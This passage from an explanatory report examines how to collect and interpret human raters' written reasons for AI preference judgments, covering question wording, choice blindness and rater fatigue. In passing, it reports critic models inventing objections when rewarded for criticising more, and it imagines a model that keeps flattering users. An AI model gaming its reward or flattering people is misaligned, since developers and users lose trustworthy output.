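This was a small study of comments on a model's reasoning, not on people's own preferences, and no group was required to comment. Requiring comments might not have produced many more useful ones. McDonnell and colleagues cite earlier crowdsourcing work by Omar Alonso, who found that workers required to give open-ended feedback often submitted unhelpful text that was hard to filter out automatically. Alonso therefore recommended keeping such feedback optional.

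Both policies lose reasons, but an optional box has the added drawback that raters choose which judgments to explain. They may write when they are annoyed, or when the reason is easy to put into words. A developer who needs reasons for only 30% of judgments could instead require them for a random 30%. Some of the answers would be useless, but raters wouldn't have chosen which judgments to explain.

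The same experiment by Ghai and colleagues suggests that what people say matters to them depends strongly on what the screen shows. Another group of 12 saw the model's predictions without the chart, and most of their comments were about the person's job. People who saw the chart commented on many more facts, and 81 of their comments were about the weights it displayed. Some objected to things they might never have raised themselves, such as the weight the model gave to being married.

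### A checklist or a blank box

Survey researchers have studied this choice for decades with split-ballot experiments, which give different versions of a question to comparable groups. Kalton and Schuman (1982) explain in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* that these experiments can show that wording changes the answers, but usually can't show which version is right. There is no outside record against which to check an opinion or a reason for preferring one chatbot answer to another.

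The best-known example of the risk of using a fixed list of answers comes from the winter of 1976–77. In late 1976, energy was not among the top seven or so answers when the polling company Gallup asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. By March 1977, after a winter of gas and heating-oil shortages, 23% of people volunteered the energy crisis, according to Resources' *Public Perceptions of the Energy Problem*. The new worry showed up at once because the questions were open. That year, Schuman and Presser compared an open question with a fixed list that omitted it, and almost nobody given the list mentioned it. People evidently took the list as a guide to what sort of answer was wanted.

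A list of reasons for rejecting an answer can go out of date in the same way. Suppose a developer draws up the list in spring and releases a new model in summer that keeps praising users' questions. If the list has no box for flattery, raters will mostly tick something close, such as "too long", and the developer will see a rise in complaints about length.

A list of answers can also change which groups seem to hold an opinion. Schuman and Presser (1977), in *Question Wording as an Independent Variable in Survey Analysis*, compared open questions with lists in national samples and found that the choice could affect the apparent relationship between people's answers and their education. A developer studying whether graduates and non-graduates reject a model's answers for different reasons could therefore reach different conclusions with a checklist than with a blank box.

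But lists do help people remember. Kalton and Schuman describe surveys that list newspapers or television programmes and ask people which ones they read or watched. People report more when they are given a list, though some of the extra reports are probably mistakes about when they read or watched something. A checkbox marked "talks down to the user" would probably work similarly. Raters who felt vaguely irritated by the sourdough answer would recognise the complaint and tick the box, but so would a few raters who hadn't minded the answer until they read the label.

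The practical solution is to give raters a blank box first and then a list of reasons to tick. Raters write their own reason before seeing the listed ones, and the ticks make the answers easy to count. Effortmark's *Book review* (2011), a practitioner's discussion of Schuman and Presser's book on survey questions, also advises starting with open questions and testing a lot. CH-Wang and colleagues followed this order when they built their lists from pilot comments, but their later raters saw the finished lists from the start. Repeating the open stage for each new model, even with a few dozen raters, would show whether the list had missed something.

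### Instructions and room to write

People may report more when a question is slightly longer, even if the added words contain no new information. Kalton and Schuman review experiments by the survey researcher Charles Cannell and colleagues in which interviewers asked some people, "What health problems have you had in the past year?" They told others first that the next question was about health problems and that they were asking it of everyone in the survey. This second group's answers were not significantly longer, but they included more health problems. Cannell's group suggests that the extra words gave people more time to think, made the question clearer and led them to believe it was important.

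The experimenters assumed that more reports meant more accurate reporting, because earlier research had shown that people forget illnesses. That assumption is less safe for faults in an AI answer. Raters who believe a project wants many objections may invent some, as critic models do when a developer rewards them for criticising more passages. A project that tries longer instructions should therefore have other raters check some of the extra objections.

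Cannell's group also told respondents to think carefully and take their time, and had interviewers comment on the respondents' effort. An interviewer might tell someone who rushed, "You answered that quickly." An annotation form could show a similar comment automatically when a rater submits two words after a few seconds.

Instructions about length also affect the reasons raters give. When Kutlu and colleagues gave no guidance in their pilots, workers tended to paste passages too short to explain anything. Asking for two or three sentences worked better. NVIDIA's upper limit for HelpSteer3 probably made justifications shorter and narrower. A developer who wants more than one reason should set a low minimum and a generous maximum. The text box should be large enough for the length requested, since raters may assume from a single-line box that a few words are enough.

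More detailed instructions don't always help. Kutlu and colleagues first gave workers precise definitions and examples of each level of relevance. Workers complained about how much they had to read, and the definitions made them less sure which level a page belonged to. Every new batch of pages also included cases that the instructions didn't cover. The researchers settled on short instructions and everyday labels such as "Probably Relevant".

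### Before or after the choice

Bansal and colleagues used forms with the choice first and a box for explaining it underneath. Ghai and colleagues also asked for the rating before the comment. With this order, the label should be closer to what the rater would have given without a reason field. But the rater has already committed to an answer and may write a defence of it, leaving out anything that counted against it. In the sourdough case, a rater who has just picked A has little reason to mention that B was more complete.

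Asking for notes first would probably preserve more of these mixed feelings, but writing them may change the preference itself. Drapeau's experiment suggests a compromise in which raters choose, explain, and then get a chance to change their minds. If the form stores both choices, the developer can see how often raters change their choice after explaining it. To find out whether explaining caused the changes, the project would also have to let some raters reconsider without writing anything.

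### One weak question, rewritten three ways

Bansal's forms include an explanation box for "A few lines (1-2) to explain your choice." Raters can fill it in by praising the answer they chose, without mentioning what was wrong with the other one. The table shows three alternatives, with predictions for each.

| Question | Reasons it should bring out | Reasons it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| "What put you off the answer you rejected? Quote the words if you can. If nothing did, say so." | Tone, false statements, odd phrases | Omissions, and faults spread over the whole answer |
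| "What would you add, remove or change in the answer you rejected?" | Omissions, excess length, wrong facts | Why the change matters, and objections to the whole approach |
| "Before you choose, write down anything that bothered you about each answer, however small. We want to know about irritations as well as errors." | Mild objections, including objections to the answer that wins | Which objection decided the choice |

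For the sourdough pair, raters asked for a quote will probably quote the line about forgetting, perhaps adding a word such as "patronising". Requesting a quote is the most direct way to ask for a rejection reason. The search workers' difficulties suggest that some raters will write "N/A" when they can't find a suitable passage, so the question lets them say that nothing in particular put them off.

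The same rater might write "Cut the last sentence" when asked what they would change. That is easy to act on, but it looks like a complaint about length. This question should still be the best of the three for finding omissions, because it explicitly invites additions. It also suits language feedback. In Scheurer's experiments, feedback helped revisions more when people were instructed to say how a summary should improve, although other things had changed as well.

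The request for notes before the choice explains what the project wants, an approach taken from the survey experiments. It should lead raters to record both that A leaves out a step and that B is condescending, while each of the other two questions would probably miss at least one of these points. It will also take the longest and draw the largest number of trivial complaints. Promising to take small irritations seriously matters most for raters who know the guidelines and assume that only errors count.

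These predictions combine evidence from different kinds of work, so a developer should test them with a split-ballot experiment, in which each rater sees one version at random. Someone who doesn't know which version each answer came from would then sort the answers. Suppose 5% of answers to one version mention tone. Reliably detecting a rise to 10% in another would take about 430 answers per version, each from a different rater. At the 44 cents per rationale that *DesignPref* paid, all three versions would cost about $570. Rarer objections need much larger samples, and detecting a rise from 1% to 2% would take about 2,300 answers per version and cost roughly $3,000 in all.

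## Whether the stated reason is what decided the choice

A well-designed form may lead people to give fuller reasons, but a full reason can still be wrong about what decided the choice. Psychologists have tested such explanations since the 1970s, often by changing something about a choice and then asking people to explain their choice.

### Causes that people miss

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a mock consumer survey in which 52 passers-by examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings, picked the best and explained their choice. People picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position could have affected them, nearly everyone said no. An answer's position on the screen could influence raters in the same way without appearing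 in their written reasons.

People also blame things that made no difference. In another study, students rated a film while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings, but 55% said it had lowered at least one.

Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain their choices by judging which causes are plausible, without consulting any memory of how they decided. Their main evidence is an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, in which women read a job application and rated the applicant. The researchers varied five details, including the applicant's looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The women then said how much each detail had affected each rating. A separate group, who saw only a brief description of each detail, guessed what its effect would be.

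| Rating | Correlation of readers' reports with actual effects | Correlation of readers' reports with outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The two groups agreed so closely that both were probably drawing on common beliefs, such as the idea that good grades suggest intelligence. The readers were right only where those beliefs were right. But each correlation is imprecise because it covers just five details. In a 1978 reply, Smith and Miller reanalysed the data and found evidence that the readers had some access to their own reasoning.

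Even Nisbett and Wilson think people are often right about the reasons for their choices. They expect accurate reports when the real cause is easy to notice, plausible, and has few plausible rivals. A rater who rejects an answer for an obviously wrong date probably meets these conditions. Nisbett and Wilson expect people to overlook the effects of position, of contrast with other items, and of things that didn't happen. Raters may therefore not realise that they dislike an answer because it leaves out an instruction.

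*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply, argues that sceptics confuse the process of deciding with its psychological causes. On this view, a shopper could correctly report choosing a pair of stockings because it seemed sheerer, even if its position made it seem so. Rationales could be accurate in the same limited way.

### Defending the option they had rejected

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people 15 pairs of faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants missed 87% of the swaps when they happened, according to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*. Some justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had.

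In choice blindness, people often fail to notice that their choice has been swapped and give reasons for an option they didn't pick. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* lists replications with consumer goods, moral decisions and reports of symptoms. The invented reasons are hard to spot. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* notes that earlier comparisons found no significant difference in certainty, specificity or emotion between reasons for swapped choices and reasons for genuine ones.

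Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the same thing with chatbot answers. Fifty people compared pairs of answers and explained their choices on a separate page, which showed one answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." Four times per person, the page showed the answer they had rejected. Participants detected only 9% of these swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that connected the name Lucifer with the planet Venus. The explanation page showed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

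Real forms don't swap answers, and keeping both answers on the screen makes the mistake much harder, so the undetected 91% is not an estimate of how many rationales in a real dataset are false. Participants also agreed with the dataset's original labels only 56% of the time, little better than chance, so many may have had only a slight preference. But their explanations of swapped answers were about as long as their genuine ones and took about as much time. A specific, fluent explanation is therefore weak evidence that the rater held the preference it describes.

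Some people notice a swap and say nothing. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, had 41 people choose between photographs and swapped eight of each person's choices. Participants objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. After the researchers explained the trick, participants identified 83% of the swaps they had not objected to, and they rarely mistook an unswapped trial for a swapped one. Their pupils had also widened at swaps they didn't report. In a second experiment, with black-and-white faces, 23 people later identified only 29% of the swaps they had not objected to.

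These results suggest that people know their own choices better than the original study implied, but they give less reason to trust written reasons. Of the ten people in the first experiment who never objected, nine said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for pictures they hadn't chosen. A paid rater who believes the task requires an explanation could do the same.

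### When explaining changes the choice

Asking for a reason can also alter the preference. In *Thinking Too Much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had students taste five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. The ratings of students who only tasted the jams correlated with the experts' ranking at 0.55 on average. The correlation was 0.11 for students who wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it. Wilson and Schooler suggest that people think of the reasons that are easiest to put into words, then adjust their preference to fit.

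The web-search workers in the previous section became more accurate when they had to paste in evidence. The results may differ because the evidence for a page's relevance is on the page itself, whereas few people have the vocabulary to explain how jam tastes. Expert opinion is also a debatable standard for taste.

For chatbot answers, the risk is greatest with reactions that are hard to defend. Suppose a rater dislikes the tone of the second sourdough answer, B, but has to give reasons before choosing. Completeness is easier to defend than vague irritation, so the rater writes about completeness and picks B. The reason and the label agree, but neither records the rater's initial dislike of the tone.

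### When people know their own reasons

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found much better self-knowledge than the classic studies did. Participants made 100 choices between two homes or two films, each described by nine attributes, then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices. For the typical person, reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and at 0.57 for films. Decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the homes.

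Morris and colleagues tested whether participants were just applying common beliefs by showing each person's choices to an observer, who was paid for accurate guesses about the weights. The observers' correlations were lower than the participants' own by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. The participants evidently knew something that observers couldn't work out from the choices alone.

The conditions were favourable, though, because the researchers had told participants to pay attention to how they chose and had given them a list of the attributes. Raters don't get a list of all the ways two chatbot answers differ. About half of those choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, although the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 when these participants were excluded. Participants also described their general approach to 100 choices, which may be easier than explaining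 one. A project could copy this by asking raters at the end of a session how much they care about various qualities, then comparing their responses with their labels.

Other evidence is mixed. In a student thesis, Farber (2026) had 471 people each make 27 choices between foods with nine attributes. Only 12.9% correctly named the attribute that mattered most to their choices, when guessing would give about 11%. But 27 choices are few for estimating how much each of nine attributes mattered to a person, so some of the mismatches may come from errors in those estimates.

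Carlson (2023) found that people's reports of their motives generally matched their choices, but that people who fell short of their own standards tended to misreport how much they cared about others. HelpSteer's raters would have been misreporting their motives in a similar way if they chose reasons to fit the guidelines.

### Inferring reasons from the choices

Another approach ignores what raters say and looks for patterns in what they choose. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, apply it to seven preference datasets in three steps:

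1. *Find the differences.* A program turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracts one answer's list from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes complex data with a few features at a time, learns 32 features for each dataset. A typical pair differs on about four.
2. *Name them.* GPT-5 reads five pairs that differ strongly on a feature and describes the difference, for example "uses emojis". A smaller model applies that description to 300 other pairs. The researchers drop the feature if the results don't match its values.
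3. *Test them against the choices.* For each feature, the researchers fit

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(α + β × z + γ × difference in length)

where z is positive if A has more of the feature and negative if B does. The length term keeps a feature from getting credit just because it tends to appear in longer answers.

Raising a feature by one standard deviation multiplies a response's odds of being chosen by e^β. In Community Alignment, the average β for writing in paragraphs instead of lists is −0.37, so each standard deviation multiplies the odds by 0.69. Across individual raters, β has a standard deviation of 0.42, so about 18% of raters prefer paragraphs.

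The 32 features predict choices fairly well. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they score 0.67 on average, against 0.77 for an ordinary reward model. They do nearly as well as the reward model on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on anonymous chatbots, but on Anthropic's early dataset they achieve only 30% of its improvement over guessing. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, so we can learn little from these results about how often accuracy decides a choice.

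The researchers also compared the features with 5,000 of Community Alignment's written explanations, which the method had not used. GPT-5 judged that 60% of the explanations mentioned at least one of the features on which the answers differed most, compared with 33% for four randomly chosen features on which the answers did not differ.

This supports the explanations less than it seems to. The comparison ignored direction, so an explanation that praised an answer for discussing AI would match the feature "does not discuss AI". It also counted any prominent difference between the answers, whether or not that difference had affected the choice. A rater who invented a reason after choosing would probably mention a prominent difference too. The result shows that raters mostly write about the answers they were given, but not that they identify what decided their choice.

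Statistics can also suggest the wrong reason for a choice. In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowers an answer's chance of being chosen by 34 percentage points. Movva and colleagues suspect that raters found these mentions irrelevant, though the result could be mistaken for hostility to environmentalism. For instance, someone who wanted help building a website got advice about hosts that use renewable energy. A sentence from the rater explaining the choice could show which interpretation is right.

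*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to propose principles that could explain the choices in individual pairs, then groups the principles and ranks them by testing them on the data. Movva and colleagues compared the top ten features from this method and their own on each of five datasets. Of their own 50 features, 43 predicted choices to a statistically significant degree, compared with 28 of the 50 from *Inverse Constitutional AI*. The older method tended to produce general principles and did not identify Arena users' preference for headings and lists. Its language model is in much the same position as Nisbett and Bellows's outsiders, who could only suggest causes that sounded plausible.

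*From Weights to Words* combines people's choices with what they say about their preferences. A language model writes possible reasons for choosing each option, then condenses them into 10 or 15 qualities. After each choice, the system shows people what it has inferred about their tastes and lets them correct it. The final model stays close to the tastes people have confirmed unless their choices suggest otherwise. In experiments on moral dilemmas and films, with about 450 people each, these corrections improved predictions of later choices, so people's statements contained information that their choices had not yet revealed. The experiments didn't cover chatbot answers, and the qualities also described those answers less well.

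### What comments and statistics each miss

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 comparisons, each with a written reason. In 4,000 of them, only one of the two answers uses a bulleted list, and in 30, only one is condescending.

| | Bulleted list | Condescension |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons where the answers differ | 4,000 | 30 |
| Choices | 2,400 for the list, 1,600 against | 10 for the condescending answer, 20 against |
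| Chance of a split this uneven if raters don't care | Practically none | About 1 in 10 |
| Raters who mention it | 40 | 12 |

The raters' choices clearly show that lists affect preferences, but only 1% of the raters who saw the difference mentioned it. Some may not have noticed that it affected them, and others may have thought it too trivial to report. Anyone who relied on the comments would badly underestimate the effect of lists.

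The choices are inconclusive about condescension. An autoencoder with 32 features would probably not have a feature for it, since condescension occurs in 0.3% of pairs here and the rarest feature that Movva and colleagues list for Chatbot Arena occurs in 1%. But 12 people complained about condescension in their comments, and a developer who reads those comments can investigate.

### Labels without a settled preference

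A rater can only explain a preference they have, and Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some labels don't express one. Some people answer only to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant, but RLHF treats each label as a measurement of a preference the rater already holds. Averaging many labels cancels random errors around a real preference, but it can't recover a preference that nobody had or correct a consistent bias caused by the wording. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that developers should check whether labels are stable before working out how to combine them.

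PRISM identified 683 cases in which one participant had scored two nearly identical exchanges. In 20% of them, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. It then classified, by likely cause, each of the 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt, reply and model were exactly the same.

| Likely cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No real preference | 25 | A routine greeting scored 10, 50 and 100 |
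| Preference formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Mistake in doing the task | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political judgment scored 63 and 85 |

The researchers selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the first row doesn't mean that 57% of PRISM's labels lack a preference. PRISM's participants also scored up to four replies side by side, and a greeting may have scored lower once because the other replies were better.

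Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many labels reflect stable preferences, especially when one answer is clearly better. Their case that some labels do not is stronger for judgments about values and harm. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the same person scored two equivalent requests more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

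If a form requires a reason and has no option for a tie, a rater with no preference between two greetings has to pick one and then find a difference to mention, perhaps that the chosen one sounds friendlier.

Invented reasons can distort any count of what raters care about. Suppose 200 of 1,000 raters have no preference, and half of them complain about length because it is easy to see. If 50 of the other 800 sincerely object to length, 100 of the 150 complaints are invented. A project can reduce the problem by letting raters answer "no real preference" or "I can't say why".

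Written reasons can also show that raters are judging different things. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean comforting. Each will label consistently, so a repeat test won't reveal the difference.

### Treating a reason as a proposed criterion

Suppose the rater in the sourdough example chose A only because it was on the right, and came up with "B talks down to me" afterwards. The rationale is false, but it still contains a criterion the rater would probably endorse on reflection, that answers shouldn't be condescending. No rater would endorse choosing an answer for its position, and a developer wouldn't want a model to learn to do that. For deciding how a model should behave, the criteria people endorse can therefore be more useful than the actual causes of their choices.

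A developer can check whether people endorse the criterion by later asking the same rater and several others whether condescension should count against an answer. The list of criteria they see should include a few that nobody proposed, because people tend to accept what they are shown, like the translators who kept false error marks.

An experiment can test whether the criterion also affects choices. The developer removes the two condescending remarks from B, changes nothing else, and has new raters compare A with either the original B or the edited one. If the edited B wins more often, the remarks do make people less likely to choose B, even if something else decided the first rater's choice. Endorsement alone can't show how heavily to weigh condescension against completeness, and choices are better evidence for that.

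Developers can also ask raters about patterns in their choices that nobody wrote down. On Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowers an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and many of the refused requests were for sexual or harmful content. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where this pattern was strongest, which raised a reward model's accuracy on safety questions from 9% to 46% with no loss elsewhere. The researchers decided themselves that those votes shouldn't count. If they had asked the voters, some might have disowned the pattern and others might have explained why they stood by it.

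## Fatigue over a session and over months

A rater who writes three specific complaints about the first pair of the day may write only "A is clearer" about the fortieth. No published study seems to have tested whether this happens with preference data. The evidence comes from surveys and other kinds of annotation, and at first it appears to conflict.

### Why text should suffer before clicks

Krosnick (1991), in *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures*, applied the idea of satisficing, or settling for a good-enough answer, to survey questions that take effort to answer. A careful respondent works out what the question means, recalls what is relevant, forms a judgment and turns it into an answer. In weak satisficing, people do all of this superficially, while in strong satisficing they skip straight to an answer. Both are more likely when the question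 is hard and the respondent is less able or less motivated.

A rater who satisfices weakly might stop at the first fault that comes to mind. A rater who satisfices strongly might pick the left-hand answer and type "more helpful" without reading either one.

Fatigue should affect written reasons before it affects preference labels, because reasons take more work. After choosing an answer, the rater still has to remember what was wrong with the other one and put it into words. Survey respondents skip open questions much more often than closed ones, and Zuell, Menold and Koerber, in *The Influence of the Answer Box Size on Item Nonresponse*, attribute this to the extra effort.

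Text is also harder to check than clicks, because a project has no answer key for reasons. Length and writing time are easy to record, but Schmidt, Gummer and Roßmann (2020) warn in *Effects of Respondent and Survey Characteristics on the Response Quality* that both can mislead. A short answer may be complete, and a slow one may mean the question was confusing.

### Evidence of decline

The clearest evidence comes from *Effects of Questionnaire Length on Participation and Indicators of Response Quality* (2009), in which Galesic and Bosnjak shuffled the blocks of questions in a web survey so that the same question came early for some people and late for others. People answered later questions faster, wrote less in the text boxes and gave more uniform ratings. The true decline may be larger, because the least motivated people had probably quit before the end.

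In two experiments, one with eye tracking, Neuert (2024, *The Effect of Question Positioning on Data Quality in Web Surveys*) also found lower data quality for a question placed at the end. Schmidt and colleagues looked at 29 web surveys that asked an open question about the country's most important problem. The later the question came, the fewer answers the researchers could interpret, although the surveys also differed in other ways.

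*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed record of decline over a longer period of annotation. Over about ten weeks, three students labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their native language. Agreement fell from a kappa of 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. The average run of identical labels also grew, from 1.4–1.5 during training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches, though the trend was clear for only two of the students. The researchers interpret the longer runs as a sign that the students were labelling without paying close attention.

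Longer runs could also come from a change in the mix of tweets rather than from fatigue. With the dataset's overall mix of 42% negative, 43% neutral and 15% positive, tweets in random order would produce runs averaging about 1.6 tweets. A randomly ordered batch split evenly between negative and neutral would average 2.

The fall in agreement followed the students' schedules more closely than their labelling speed. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three labelled within the same minute and 0.65 for tweets they labelled more than a day apart. As deadlines and exams approached, the students spread their work over more days. They also sped up, from about 20 seconds per tweet to under 9, but most of that change came before agreement dropped.

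The 0.98 is suspiciously high. Three people working independently would seldom reach the same tweet in the same minute, yet these students did 901 times. They had no access to one another's labels, but they may have been sitting together and talking. If so, part of the later decline reflects the end of shared sessions rather than tiredness. The study also has no data on written reasons, because nobody used the comment field.

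### Evidence of stability

In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) studied crowd workers for up to nine months as they described images, wrote questions and answers about them, or checked other people's answers. The study included every worker who completed at least 100 tasks. Other workers judged whether each piece of text was correct. The researchers also roughly measured variety by calculating the share of two-word sequences in consecutive tasks that differed from one another.

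| Task | Accuracy, start to end | Variety of wording, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 97.9% to 96.6% | 82.4% to 78.4% |
| Writing questions and answers | 88.4% to 87.5% | 60.7% to 54.0% |
| Checking answers | 88.1% to 89.0% | No text |

Accuracy hardly changed. The wording became more repetitive, but Hata and colleagues consider the loss of two or three distinct word pairs per task small. They classified 7% of the people describing images and 2% of those writing questions as satisficers, who wrote correct sentences that would fit almost any picture.

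In written reasons, that kind of repetition is a bigger problem than inaccuracy. "A is clearer and more complete" is true of many pairs, so a rater could paste it into all of them and pass every check for correctness while recording almost nothing about the answers.

The workers were also steady partly because of who stayed. Only 657 of the 2,674 people who described images reached 100 tasks, and anyone who felt tired could stop. In a follow-up experiment with 1,134 workers, Hata and colleagues accepted work only above an accuracy threshold of either 70% or 96%. Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% with both thresholds. But when workers could see their own score and needed 96%, 200 of 267 stopped after falling below it. Most people seem to have left instead of changing how carefully they worked.

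In *Cascading Biases*, Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022) looked for shortcuts by 73 crowd workers who were asked to write difficult multiple-choice questions about short passages. They recorded how long the workers took, how much they typed and copied, whether the correct answer was the first option, and whether it came from the passage's first or last sentence. The correlations between these measures and a question's place in a worker's sequence ranged from −0.09 to 0.02, so there was no sign that workers took more shortcuts as they went on.

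The workers were asked to write at most 32 questions each and wrote about 17 on average, which may be too few to tire anyone. Averaging across workers could also hide fatigue in some and improvement with practice in others. Workers did differ in how often they took shortcuts, and those who took more tended to do worse on puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. A project might therefore learn more from knowing who wrote a justification than from knowing when it was written.

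### What explains the difference

Much of the conflict disappears once we separate length and variety from accuracy, because people can keep giving correct answers while writing less or repeating themselves. The freedom to leave also matters. Crowd workers could drop out, but the three students had to finish a fixed set of tweets, and they put the work off.

Burchell and Marsh (1992), in *The effect of questionnaire length on survey response*, counted reasons directly, and their result complicates this explanation. They interviewed 300 people in Britain about work, in sessions that typically lasted an hour and a half. They asked everyone to explain high unemployment and to say who has trouble finding a job and why, but half the people got these questions after about 37 minutes and the other half after about 73. The early group gave 5.01 reasons on average and the late group 5.25, a difference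 that could easily be due to chance.

However, the interviewers kept asking "What other reasons?", which an ordinary annotation form doesn't do. The interviewers' presence may have made up for any loss of effort. This is a good argument for adding a follow-up question to the form, though it would be easier to ignore than an interviewer.

The number of reasons also varied more between people in the late group, with a variance of 4.84 against 3.28. Burchell and Marsh suggest that respondents gain power as an interview goes on, so the talkative say more and the reluctant say less. If raters behave the same way, average length could stay constant while a few talkative raters supply a growing share of the reasons.

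### Stopping early

Fatigue can also shorten the work. In *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), 11 people held 200 conversations with chatbots about personal topics and then annotated every turn. Each conversation needed at least five exchanges and could run as long as the participant liked. The longest had 11 exchanges, but only 38 of the 200 conversations had more than six.

The researchers call this "a direct consequence of per-turn annotation burden". For each turn, participants answered at least ten yes-or-no questions twice, once about what the chatbot had done and once about what they would have preferred. They also wrote their own version of the reply and compared three versions in pairs, answering four questions per pair. Each additional turn therefore required at least 32 more answers and another written reply in the same sitting.

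No group used a lighter form, so some participants may have stopped because they ran out of things to say. But it is also plausible that the form discouraged longer conversations, and no check on the text would reveal what was lost as a result. One of the questions asks whether the chatbot repeated advice it had already given. Repetition is more likely in long conversations, so a form that encourages people to stop after six exchanges will make it look rarer than it is.

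### When strain changes the preference itself

Tired raters may write less about the same preferences, but working conditions could also change what they prefer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that raters under prolonged stress, for example from reading about abuse or self-harm, start to favour answers that offer immediate and unconditional comfort. They describe the effect on the labels as

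observed preference = p + f × δ

where p is the probability that an unstrained rater prefers an answer, f is the share of judgments made under strain, and δ is how far strain moves that probability.

Suppose two answers are evenly matched, 20% of judgments come from strained raters, and strain makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the more comforting answer. The comforting answer then wins 53% of the time. A Bradley-Terry reward model that fits this rate exactly scores the comforting answer log(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12, points higher. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of the comforting answer by e^(0.12/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. If β is 0.1, the odds more than triple.

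Collecting more labels under the same conditions doesn't remove the bias from fatigue, because the errors are all in the same direction. Checking agreement between raters won't reveal the bias either if most of them are similarly tired.

All these values are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and that direct evidence from preference ranking is limited. With timestamps and rater identities, a company could check whether preferences drift within a session, especially after distressing prompts. The hypothesis would lose support if the drift disappeared after accounting for the topic, the model version and changes to the guidelines.

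Outsiders rarely have those records, so the paper's proposed pilot study would measure comforting language in the output of three versions of a public model, Tulu 3 8B. It would test whether the measurements are reliable, but it couldn't show whether strain influenced any rater.

Written reasons would make the company's check more informative. If raters increasingly complained late in a session that answers were cold, the company could see which standard had changed, which labels alone wouldn't show. But if fatigue makes raters write less, they may leave out those complaints late in the session, when the check needs them.

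### How the third objection disappears

Suppose a rater has three objections to an answer: it gets a date wrong, leaves out a step and talks down to the reader. The rater always writes the first objection, because the form requires something, and decides after each one whether to write the next. The rater continues 80% of the time when fresh and 50% of the time when tired. The table shows what 100 justifications written in each state would contain.

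| | Fresh | Tired |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong date | 100 | 100 |
| Missing step | 80 | 50 |
| Condescension | 64 | 25 |
| Objections per justification | 2.44 | 1.75 |

The label is the same in both columns, and the box is never empty. Mentions of the date don't change, while mentions of condescension fall by 61%. Anyone counting complaints would see condescension drop from 26% of the total to 14% and might conclude that raters had stopped minding it.

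Extra raters help less when everyone is tired. If three raters share all three objections and write them in this order, fatigue lowers the chance that at least one mentions condescension from 95% to 58%.

### The missing test

A project could find out whether this happens by adapting Galesic and Bosnjak's design:

1. Give 100 raters the same 40 pairs, shuffled separately for each person, and require a justification for every choice.
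2. Record breaks, the time spent on each pair and the point at which anyone quits.
3. Have people who can't see a justification's position count the separate objections in it.
4. Compare early and late justifications on length, number of objections, variety of wording and mentions of tone.

The analysis would estimate

objections = rater's usual number + pair's usual number + b × position

where a negative b means that raters give fewer objections as the session goes on. Shuffling is essential, since a run of easy pairs at the end would otherwise look like fatigue. Raters who quit leave no late justifications, so the project should report how many did and compare early and late text from the same people.

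With 100 raters, there would be 1,000 justifications from the first ten positions and 1,000 from the last ten. That is roughly enough to detect a fall from 5% to 2.5% in the share that mention tone. To study fatigue over months, the project could repeat the session with the same raters every few weeks, drawing new pairs at random from a single pool.

Half the raters, chosen at random, should also see "Anything else?" after they give their first reason. If their justifications decline less late in the session than the other raters' do, then tired raters still have objections they aren't writing down, and asking again is enough to get them.

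## Pay, effort and text written by chatbots

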